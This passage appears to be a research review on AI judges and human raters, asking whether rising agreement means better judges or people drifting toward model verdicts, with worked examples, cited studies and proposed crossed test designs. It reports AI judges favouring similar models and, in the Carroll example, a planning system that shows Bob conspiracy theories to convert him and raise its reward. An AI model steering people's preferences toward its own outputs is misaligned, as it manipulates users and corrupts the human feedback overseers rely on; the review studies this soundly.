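The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models were more similar in the more accurate groups. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company.

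Newer models show the same pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed together on 3.3% of one set of questions, compared with the about 0.1% expected from their average pairwise correlation.

Part of this could be an artefact of the tests. Some multiple-choice questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, so strong models that find the right answer are all marked wrong for the same choice. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors, which may make the trend in multiple-choice errors look steeper than it is. This can't explain all of the agreement, because models also agree unusually often where there is no answer key, as with the highlighted sentences.

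Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. They asked nine models to mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. A developer can't avoid this bias just by choosing a judge from another company, because models from different companies can also be very similar.

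### How people's verdicts would shift

The judges differ from earlier human raters in a shared direction, which suggests a way to detect whether people have moved toward the models. If they have, their verdicts should have shifted in that direction. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which set out to test it.

Suppose raters in 2023 gave two answers 3 out of 5 each, while a panel of AI judges gave the first answer 4 and the second 2. New raters now score the same two answers. If people have moved toward the judges, the first score should rise and the second should fall. If people have merely become harder to please, both scores should fall. If their tastes have changed for some unrelated reason, the changes should not correlate with the judges' scores across many answers.

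This test can appear to show people moving toward the judges even if nobody's taste has changed. If the 2023 raters happened to score an answer too low, the judges will seem to rate it more highly than people do, and the new raters will probably score it higher too. Researchers can avoid this error by splitting the 2023 raters into two groups, using one to measure how the judges differed from people and the other to measure how people have changed since.

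The items also need to be matters of preference, because on factual questions people and models could both be getting closer to the truth. The judges should be older than the new human labels, because a newer model may have learned from people whose tastes had already changed. In that case, the model would have moved toward the people.

A first test of whether chatbots are shaping people's choices could build on Parikh's comparison of his models' answers with a survey of American students from around 2004, long before chatbots. Asked to name a tree, 31% of the students said "oak" first, while 95% of the models' answers were "oak". Asked for a fruit, 14% of the students said "orange", but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange". If chatbots are having an effect, a new survey of similar students should find more of them saying "oak" and fewer saying "orange", with similar shifts in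 many other categories. A change in one or two categories would mean little, since fashions change for other reasons. Naming a tree is also very different from judging an essay, so a serious test would need people to rescore old chatbot answers.

Nobody appears to have run this test on people's verdicts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a November paper on rising standards among people who evaluate AI, notes that researchers had not examined whether the same comparison would get a different verdict later. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers a related subject, correlated errors among models and the limits on how far such bias is transmitted. It found that the errors of three models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But it concerns forecasts, which events eventually prove right or wrong.

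*PRISM-X* (2026) returned to the same people after two years. In 2025, 92% agreed that their 2023 descriptions of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence that their preferences were stable, but it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words, and people can stand by a general description while judging particular answers differently. Asking them to compare the same pairs of answers again, without showing them their earlier choices, would have been a better test.

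## Why one rising rate cannot show who moved, and which comparisons can

Suppose a 2023 study found 70% agreement between an AI judge and human raters, and a 2026 study found 78% for a newer judge. The newer judge may be better, or people may have adopted the older judge's verdicts. To tell which, a researcher has to score both judges against both the old and the new human labels.

### Two ways from 70% to 78%

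Take 100 items with two possible verdicts each. At first, people match the reference judgement on 90 of them and the model matches it on 75. Their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to err where people do. With only two verdicts, people and the model agree when both match the reference or both miss it:

(0.90 × 0.75) + (0.10 × 0.25) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

In case A, the model improves until it matches the reference on 85 items, and people stay as they were:

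(0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78

In case B, the model stays as it was, but people adopt its verdict on a random 27% of the items, perhaps after years of using it. They now agree with it on all of those items and still on 70% of the rest:

0.27 + (0.73 × 0.70) = 0.78

The model they copy is less accurate than they were, so their own match with the reference falls to 86%:

(0.27 × 0.75) + (0.73 × 0.90) = 0.86

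Agreement rises by eight points in both cases, but the developer has a better judge only in case A. In case B, the judge is the same as before and the raters are worse. Correcting for chance doesn't distinguish the two cases. If the two verdicts are equally common, Cohen's kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.56 in both.

### Scoring both models against both sets of labels

The researcher can tell the cases apart by having new raters relabel the original 100 items and then scoring both models against both sets of labels. In case B, the new model is a later release that gives the same verdicts as the old one.

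| | Case A: old model | Case A: new model | Case B: old model | Case B: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old labels** | 70% | 78% | 70% | 70% |
| **New labels** | 70% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

Comparing a 2023 study with a 2026 study shows only the old model's agreement with old labels and the new model's agreement with new labels, which are 70% and 78% in both case A and case B. The other two combinations distinguish the cases. The new model's agreement with old labels is 78% in case A and 70% in case B, while the old model's agreement with new labels is 70% in case A and 78% in case B.

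Researchers who monitor AI systems already use the old-label comparison. *Who Drifted* (2026) considers a company whose AI judge starts giving its product lower scores, when a silent update may have changed the judge. It proposes an "anchor set" of fixed items with frozen human labels, where only a change in the judge can change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends running such a check before a replacement judge scores anything important. If the new judge only gives higher or lower scores overall, researchers can adjust for that. If it ranks the items differently, they have to score the old material again, and if it can no longer tell the items apart, they shouldn't use it.

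School testing programs routinely have new people label old items. NAEP, the National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States, calls this trend scoring. Its system gives current scorers answers that earlier scorers have already marked, and compares the two sets of scores. For the 2020 reading test for nine-year-olds, scorers re-marked answers from 2012 (NAEP, *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*). Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the purpose is to find out whether scorers have become stricter or more lenient.

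NAEP also has a second scorer mark between 5% and 25% of the current answers, depending on the sample, which gives a baseline rate of agreement among today's scorers. If that rate is much higher than their rate of agreement with the earlier scores, the standard has probably changed. If both rates are equally low, the scorers may just disagree a lot.

New labels are comparable with old ones only if the researcher collects them in the same way. Nakayashiki and Watanabe warn that giving crowd workers the model's instructions can make people look more like models than they are. If the 2023 raters had loose instructions and the 2026 raters have the detailed rubric that the AI judge uses, agreement could rise without any change in what people value. The new raters also need to label without seeing a model's verdict.

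More careful raters can produce part of the same rise. In the example, people who made no errors would match the reference on all 100 items and the unchanged model on 75. So up to five points of a rise measured with new labels could come from raters taking more care, without anyone copying the model.

### Splitting the rise into a model part and a human part

If only one side has moved, the table gives the answer directly. If both have moved, a researcher can divide the rise by changing one thing at a time, for example the model first and then the labels:

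model part = (old labels, new model) − (old labels, old model)

human part = (new labels, new model) − (old labels, new model)

Each bracket is an agreement rate, and the two parts add up to the total change. In case A, the model part is eight points and the human part is zero, and in case B it is the reverse.

The result can depend on which change comes first. Suppose people adopt the old model's verdict on 27% of items, as in case B. A new model then corrects 10 of the old model's 25 errors and makes no new ones. The four rates are:

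| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old labels** | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| **New labels** | 78.1% | 81.2% |

Changing the model first gives a model part of 8.0 points and a human part of 3.2. Changing the labels first gives a model part of 3.1 and a human part of 8.1. The results differ because people have copied the old model's error on about three of the ten items that the new model corrects. Correcting those errors mostly adds agreement with the old labels but removes agreement with the new ones, because people now make the errors that the new model has corrected.

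Neither order is more correct than the other. Averaging their results gives about 5.6 points for the model and 5.7 for the people. This treats both sides alike but hides how much the two changes interact, which readers can see if all four rates are published.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the first of these orders for the more general problem of models whose predictions change what they predict. For example, a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A new model's error after release is its error on the existing data plus the change in its error as people respond to it. They call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the second "steering". Similarly, an AI judge can gain agreement by learning what people prefer or by steering people toward its own verdicts.

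### When the items change too

Most new studies also use new items, because researchers want to know how well a judge grades current chatbots. Suppose neither the model nor the people have changed, but the new items are easier. People match the reference on 95% of them and the model matches it on 81%, again with independent errors, so people and the model agree on 78%.

Easier items can produce the same rates as either case, depending on whether they come with the new labels or the new model. If the old labels cover old items and the new labels cover new, easier ones, both models score 70% with the old labels and 78% with the new labels, as in case B. If the researcher scores the old model on an old test and the new model on an easier one, the old model gets 70% and the new model 78%, as in case A.

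With two models, two sets of labels and two sets of items, there are eight combinations, but a researcher can fill only six. Nobody can go back to collect 2023 labels on answers that chatbots wrote in 2026. The practical solution is to fill the table using the original items, and then add one more comparison:

item part = (new labels, new model, new items) − (new labels, new model, old items)

A researcher who skips the old items can't separate the item part from the human part.

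### How many comparisons it takes

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of comparisons needed for each cell of the table:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.78 × 0.22) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 470

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 70% and 78%. Detecting a four-point difference would take about 2,000 comparisons per cell. The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, so ten votes on the same pair of answers, or a hundred from one person, provide less information than the same number of independent votes.

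Using the same items in every cell reduces the number of items needed, because only items whose agreement changes are informative. In case A, if the new model corrects ten errors in every 100 items and makes no new ones, about 120 items are enough to compare the two models against the old labels. Comparing old and new labels requires more items, because the new raters make their own mistakes on different items. If they make mistakes 10% of the time, as the first raters did, case B needs about 250 items.

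Real raters may be less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had originally called one answer only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers left those pairs out when testing models. Such reversals do not necessarily change the average agreement rate, but they increase the number of items a study needs. Dropping the slight preferences also makes the test easier, so a researcher who drops them has to apply the same rule to every cell.

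### What researchers have run so far

No published study appears to have used the full crossed design, with two generations of AI judges and two generations of human labels on the same items. Related work also seems rare. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews 50 works, of which 23 are single-shot studies in which nobody has time to adapt and only seven examine people and systems adapting to each other.

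Existing studies cover parts of this design. The MT-Bench series from Norman and colleagues measures the model part for 2024 to 2026 and is nearly flat, so that part is small. Measuring the human part requires new labels, and the largest relevant study is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. It uses 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions did not change. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie, or say that both answers were bad.

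The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same network address on the same pair, so a changing crowd of voters does not explain the increase. People became harder to satisfy, but they did not change their minds about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

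The items in that study changed because voters wrote new prompts each time. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, so harder prompts probably don't explain it. The researchers did not score any AI judge, so the study can't show whether people moved toward one. The results do suggest that the effect of people's changing standards on agreement depends on the question raters are asked. A judge with a fixed standard would increasingly disagree with people about whether an answer is acceptable, but could keep agreeing with them about which of two answers is better.

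Fixed references can remove this kind of drift. For each of 18 models, the researchers used only pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, then subtracted the estimate from the model's results. This correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without a fixed reference, the drift can go unnoticed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracks one AI agent with two human reviewers and recommends having raters overlap, so that a change of reviewer doesn't look like a change in the agent. Even then, if both reviewers become more lenient together, the scores look the same as if the agent had improved.

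In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Jiabin Zheng (2026) makes up for the missing old labels by using an AI rater as the fixed reference. Human reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, scored new papers every year from 2018 to 2025. In early 2025, another team had one family of models review the papers from all eight years with a single prompt. The AI rater's standard was therefore the same for every year, so if it rewarded some feature of the writing more in later years, the papers must have changed. Zheng subtracts that change from the change in the human scores to estimate how far the reviewers moved.

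The clearest result is for long words that are not technical terms. The table shows how many standard deviations higher a paper scored if its abstract used more of these words than 90% of abstracts, compared with using an average number.

| | 2018–2020 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| AI rater | 0.109 | 0.094 |

On this feature, people moved away from the AI's standard. None of forty random word lists produced a similar decline, so reviewers had not just stopped responding to wording in general. Jiabin Zheng suggests that elaborate prose lost its value as a signal once chatbots could produce it easily.

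The timing supports that explanation less well. The yearly estimate for human reviewers had already dropped to nearly zero in 2020, well before ChatGPT, then partly recovered by 2022 before falling again. The study also covers a single conference, measures only the wording of abstracts, and has different papers every year. Because it uses one AI rater, it cannot show how much of a change in agreement comes from differences between models. Still, it shows how a change in people's standards can fail to show up in an agreement rate. In the later years, the AI's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.245, not far below the level usually found between two human reviewers, even though the AI and the reviewers were rewarding different things.

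The missing study would require fairly little new data. The MT-Bench answers and votes are public, so a researcher would need to have new raters judge a few hundred of the original pairs and get the old and new AI judges' verdicts on the same pairs. The old judge should be a model that many people used, since people's judgments can only have shifted toward those of models they encountered.

### When people learn from the model

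People who move toward a model may be learning from it, which is the main objection to treating case B as a loss. In case B they copied the model blindly, but they could instead read its explanations and adopt its verdict only where they had been wrong and it was right. They originally missed the reference on 10 items in 100, and the model was right on an average of 7.5 of those. With those items corrected, people would agree with the model on 77.5% of items, almost the same as in case B, but would match the reference on 97.5%, compared with 86% in case B.

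The crossed table looks nearly identical for the copiers and the learners because it shows only who moved. To find out who was right, a researcher has to look at the items on which people changed their verdicts, ideally with the same people labelling both times. The copiers change about eight verdicts in 100, six from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The learners change 7.5 in 100, all from wrong to right.

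For checkable labels, a researcher can use the known answers to tell which of these happened. For preference labels, the researcher has to approximate the reference judgement, which is defined to exclude a model's influence. A person who comes to care about a new consideration through a model therefore counts as moving away from the reference, even if they still endorse the change a year later, but that doesn't mean their earlier view was better.

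Raters' values can also change for good reasons that have little to do with persuasion by a model. A rater in 2023 may have trusted a medical answer because it cited sources. By 2026 the same rater may have seen enough invented citations to want to check them first. A judge that applies the newer, more careful standard will agree less with the 2023 labels. The ICLR reviewers may be a real example. If elaborate vocabulary stopped being a sign of effort, they were right to stop rewarding it, and an AI judge fitted to 2018 reviews would still reward it. Researchers therefore have to check a judge in current use against fresh labels too.

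### Preferences that a system can influence

The objection raises the question of whose preferences a model should match when the model can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a mathematical framework for this question. The standard description of a system that acts over time has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. The paper adds the person's state of mind, which determines how they score each step and which the system's actions can change.

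In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate the first exposure, which scores −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Bob initially wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but after his conversion he wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by both sets of preferences.

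Under one definition, a system has influenced a person if their preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, a difference between old and new labels is not enough to show that models influenced people, since tastes might have changed anyway. A researcher also needs an estimate of how people would judge if they had not used the models.

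Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and several of them correspond closely to choices about human labels:

| Which preferences count | Closest kind of label | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person had at the start | Frozen labels | Prevents legitimate changes of mind |
| Those the person has at each moment | Fresh labels | Rewards the system for changing people |
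| Those the person would have had without the system | The reference judgement | Gives up improvements that the system could bring |

The first option can go wrong in two ways. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep him one, and will even pull him back if he begins to doubt. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

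The third option avoids both the starting point and the system's influence, but people often want to be influenced, as when they use a tutor or a therapy chatbot in the hope of thinking differently afterwards. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a rule that permits influence only if the outcome is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to hold. The rule can allow good teaching, but it may allow no influence at all when those possible preferences conflict sharply, as Bob's do. They conclude that all eight options either encourage some unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Choosing which labels an AI judge should match is therefore partly a value judgement that no agreement rate can settle.

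Research on performative prediction gives a reason not to rely on fresh labels alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, and they compare this to an echo chamber. In the extreme version of case B, where people adopt the model's verdict on every item, fresh labels would show 100% agreement and the developer would see no reason to change anything, even though people's match with the reference would have fallen from 90% to 75%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding methods that produce models that do well on the data they themselves bring about, and the model in this example would meet that standard perfectly.

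The model and the people can also move at the same time. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analyse a group of people who share one AI adviser, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The adviser learns from what people believe and reports a summary back to them. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The adviser then learns from their increased confidence. Whether this runs out of control depends on a simple product:

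number of people × the adviser's trust in each person × each person's trust in the adviser

Trust here is the weight one side gives the other's stated confidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. If the product is at most 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Above 1, the group becomes increasingly confident in a false estimate. With 100 people, a weight slightly above 0.1 on each side is enough to cause this. The threshold depends on assumptions that only partly hold in real life, since people also check facts and may give any one source less weight as the group grows.

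If something like this happened with AI judges, a crossed table could show both a model part and a human part, and agreement would rise while both sides moved away from the reference. The evidence that this happens outside simulations is thin. Qiu and colleagues examined about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave access to ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to fall, or fell faster, at all three switches to a newer model version that they could test. But over the year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. It also concerns the subjects people raised with a chatbot, and these can narrow without any change in how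 people would judge two answers.

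## Raters who see or use AI output while labelling

People can move toward a model most directly by seeing its answer before or while giving their own. Psychologists call the pull of a suggested answer *anchoring*. It can change a set of labels within one sitting, without lasting change in how the raters judge.

The MT-Bench raters of 2023 had limited exposure to AI output while labelling. Each rater voted first, and saw GPT-4's verdict and explanation only if the two disagreed. The rater could then call the verdict wrong, call it reasonable but keep the original vote, or call it reasonable and change the vote. Zheng and colleagues report that raters found GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

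They take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, and their sample screen supports this. A user had asked for four catchy headlines about bio-energy that handle its ethical dilemmas carefully. GPT-4 pointed out that one assistant's headlines don't address ethics at all, and a rater who had voted for them may have missed that part of the request. But GPT-4's explanations were just as confident when it was wrong, as with the bill for ten books, so the 34% doesn't show how often raters changed to a better verdict.

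Such changes could noticeably raise an agreement rate. With either side's ties dropped, GPT-4 and the raters disagreed on 15% of first-turn votes. If the raters had changed 34% of those votes, agreement would have been

85 + (0.34 × 15) ≈ 90%

GPT-4's verdicts would be the same as before. Human-human agreement would rise too, from 81% to about 85% if the raters changed their votes independently, because everyone who changes moves to the same verdict. GPT-4 would still look slightly better than a second rater, and readers couldn't see the influence in either figure. This is only an illustration, because the 34% also covers disagreements that involved a tie, where people may change their minds more easily.

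Zheng and colleagues do not state whether the published votes are the raters' first votes or include their later changes. If changes are included, the first votes matched GPT-4's only about 77% of the time. Even the first votes were not fully independent of GPT-4, because each rater judged at least 20 questions, read GPT-4's reasoning after every disagreement, and could have picked up its criteria. These uncertainties also apply to later studies that use the votes as fixed labels.

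### What suggestions do to labels and scores

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of showing raters AI suggestions before they labelled. They preregistered their hypotheses and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers. The main dataset was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The workers marked which of 20 tags applied to each excerpt, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "family and friends" as a motivation. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a tag usually counted if at least three of them chose it.

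One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw GPT-4's tags, one as a list of "suggested tags" under the excerpt, one as the same list described as coming from AI, and one as tags already highlighted in the answer form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's tags the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the tag | No suggestions | GPT-4's tags shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81% to 87% |
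| At least four of five | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All five | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover all three formats, so telling workers that the tags came from AI did little to reduce the tags' influence. Workers most often agreed unanimously with GPT-4 when its tags were already highlighted on the form.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as the correct answers and scored the models against them. For a given tag, *precision* is the share of the model's uses of it that people also made, and *recall* is the share of people's uses that the model also made. The F1 score combines the two:

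F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its list of suggestions. When the experiment was repeated with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Each model's tags were identical in both calculations, so in the crossed table of old and new models and labels, the whole rise would count as a change in the human labels.

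The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about the New Yorkers. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which made reliance on data one of the most common personal motivations instead of the rarest.

The aided labels are not necessarily worse. With 20 tags to consider, people may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. Unaided workers agreed with each other only to a low or moderate degree, so their majority verdict is a weak standard. The community workers who created the tags had also labelled excerpts from the conversations, and comparing both groups' labels with theirs would help show which are better.

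Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may define some tags differently and that aided workers may adopt its definitions. For "health education and support", GPT-4 scored 0.20 against the unaided labels and 0.76 against the aided ones. Across all tags, GPT-4 and Llama scored 0.62 against each other, higher than either scored against the unaided workers. Labels influenced by one company's model would therefore probably also favour a judge from another company.

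Two recent papers suggest why preference labels are easy to change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from cues in the task. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters from two datasets used to train models, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. In the experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters did not notice when researchers reversed their recorded preferences. Such raters may also come to mistake a model's suggestion for their own opinion.

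### Policy experts with and without suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may be unusually easy to influence. But *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and much smaller study, found a similar effect among experts. Four specialists in international policy assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's topics already marked. The interviews averaged 44 paragraphs, and each paragraph could have several of 20 topics.

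| GPT-4 compared with the experts | Unaided experts | Experts who saw GPT-4's topics |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Recall | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.72 |

All four experts agreed more with GPT-4 on the interview where they saw its topics, but the size of the increase varied widely. One expert's kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.84 and another's only from 0.60 to 0.62. Because each expert had only two interviews, some of this variation must come from differences between the interviews.

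The suggestions also influenced which topics the experts considered. Before the labelling, all four had drawn up lists of topics from other interviews. The two who saw a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 mostly merged or deleted its entries and ended with 12. The two who worked without it ended with 27. When all four combined their lists into a final 20, they included five topics that GPT-4 had missed completely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended although it took up little of the interviews. If everyone had started from GPT-4's list, they might have left it out, and no later comparison of labels would have shown that it was missing. The same risk arises when a model drafts an AI judge's rubric and people only review it.

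The experts in this study worked through 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, an increase of 133.5%. That figure excludes one expert who was delayed by interruptions. The expert whose agreement with GPT-4 barely changed still worked almost four times as fast with suggestions, which suggests that people can save time without accepting everything the model proposes.

Schroeder and colleagues found no such time saving. Their unaided workers spent 54 seconds per excerpt, while those given GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. The aided workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that checked basic understanding, so their confidence is weak evidence that the labels improved.

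### When suggestions make raters more accurate

Good suggestions can help people label much more accurately on tasks with known answers. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 social science students decide whether tweets supported, opposed or only commented on government measures against the pandemic, or were unrelated to them. Seven students worked without suggestions and matched the experts' labels 71% of the time. Seven who saw suggestions from a fixed model matched them 91% of the time. The other seven, whose model was retrained on each student's own answers during the second round, matched them 83% of the time. Agreement among students also rose, from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 without suggestions to 0.78 with the fixed model.

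In that comparison, the model's suggestions matched the experts on 94% to 97% of the 60 tweets used to measure accuracy. Those tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The 91% therefore shows that students benefit from nearly perfect suggestions, but not how well they would do with suggestions of the model's ordinary quality.

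The study also found that the students kept about 70% of the suggestions, a share that did not grow as they became used to the model. They often corrected its mistakes, including 99 cases where the fixed model had classed an unrelated tweet as a comment on government measures. One such tweet was about the fashion model Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip. However, the researchers excluded one student who spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. This was sensible for the dataset, but it also removed the clearest case of overreliance.

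People can easily spot mistakes like the one about Campbell. A modern model's mistakes are often more plausible and may come with a persuasive explanation. *Bias in the Loop* (Jacob Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the kind of mistake matters. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI. They had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

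People caught 82% of simple errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. The study had no unaided group, so some of these misses may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than trust in AI. Still, this kind of review would mostly remove slips and leave errors in applying the rules, which matter most in a judge.

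Some attempts to encourage care didn't work. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters made no clear difference. Asking raters to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer, probably because accepting was less work. Raters who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

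Whether suggestions help overall depends on how often the model is right and how often people catch it when it is wrong:

aided accuracy = (model's accuracy × share of correct suggestions kept) + (model's error rate × share of errors corrected)

Suppose a rater choosing between two verdicts is right 75% of the time when working alone, with errors independent of the model's. When shown the model's suggestions, the rater keeps 95% of the correct ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, about the rate Jacob Beck and colleagues found for errors that required the rules to correct.

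| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's accuracy alone | 75% | 75% |
| Rater's accuracy with suggestions | 88.5% | 69% |
| Rater's agreement with the model, alone | 70% | 55% |
| Rater's agreement with the model, with suggestions | 92.5% | 85% |

Agreement rises by 22.5 points with the better model, which makes the rater more accurate, and by 30 points with the worse model, which makes the rater less accurate. In this example, the rater's accuracy would stay the same with a model that is right about 69% of the time. Seeing that a model is poor may not make people more careful. In the experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, people who first saw three wrong suggestions in a row were no better at catching later errors than people who first saw three correct ones.

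With preference labels, a researcher could measure only the last two rows. Raters who see the same suggestion will also agree more with each other, whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so human-human agreement is an even poorer ceiling for them than for independent raters.

### Raters who consult a model unasked

Raters may get AI suggestions elsewhere even if researchers show them none. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a program that detects AI-written summaries that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a research platform. Of these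 workers, 53% used copy and paste. The detector classed 55% of their summaries as AI-written, and 9% of the other workers' summaries, which implies that about a third of all the summaries came from a model.

Summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot. More recent estimates for ordinary surveys vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted in an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. With about 50 people per group, the Prolific figure is only four people, but chance cannot explain the difference between the platforms.

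Other studies use looser signs of AI use and find higher rates. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted text. Xu and Malkin regard this as an upper bound on AI use, since people also copy and paste for other reasons. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to one third in text-heavy crowd work.

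AI agents that fill in a whole survey without a person are a separate problem. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a search for them on many platforms. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), they accounted for fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, with Mechanical Turk an outlier at about 16%. The lead researcher works for Prolific, which has an interest in a reassuring answer. But in a test described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool identified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

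*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports more worrying results. On seven platforms, 6% to 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and some who failed may have been inattentive humans, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room. Both studies found that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

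None of these figures directly measures how often raters let a model choose between two answers. Xu and Malkin's method detects AI use in written responses, whereas a preference label is usually a single click. One of their results suggests that people who use chatbots for writing often answer multiple-choice questions themselves. Only 67% of the flagged participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got it right. So covert AI use may be less common for preference labels than for text. But raters who are asked to explain their verdicts in writing have a reason to open a chatbot, which may then influence the verdict as well.

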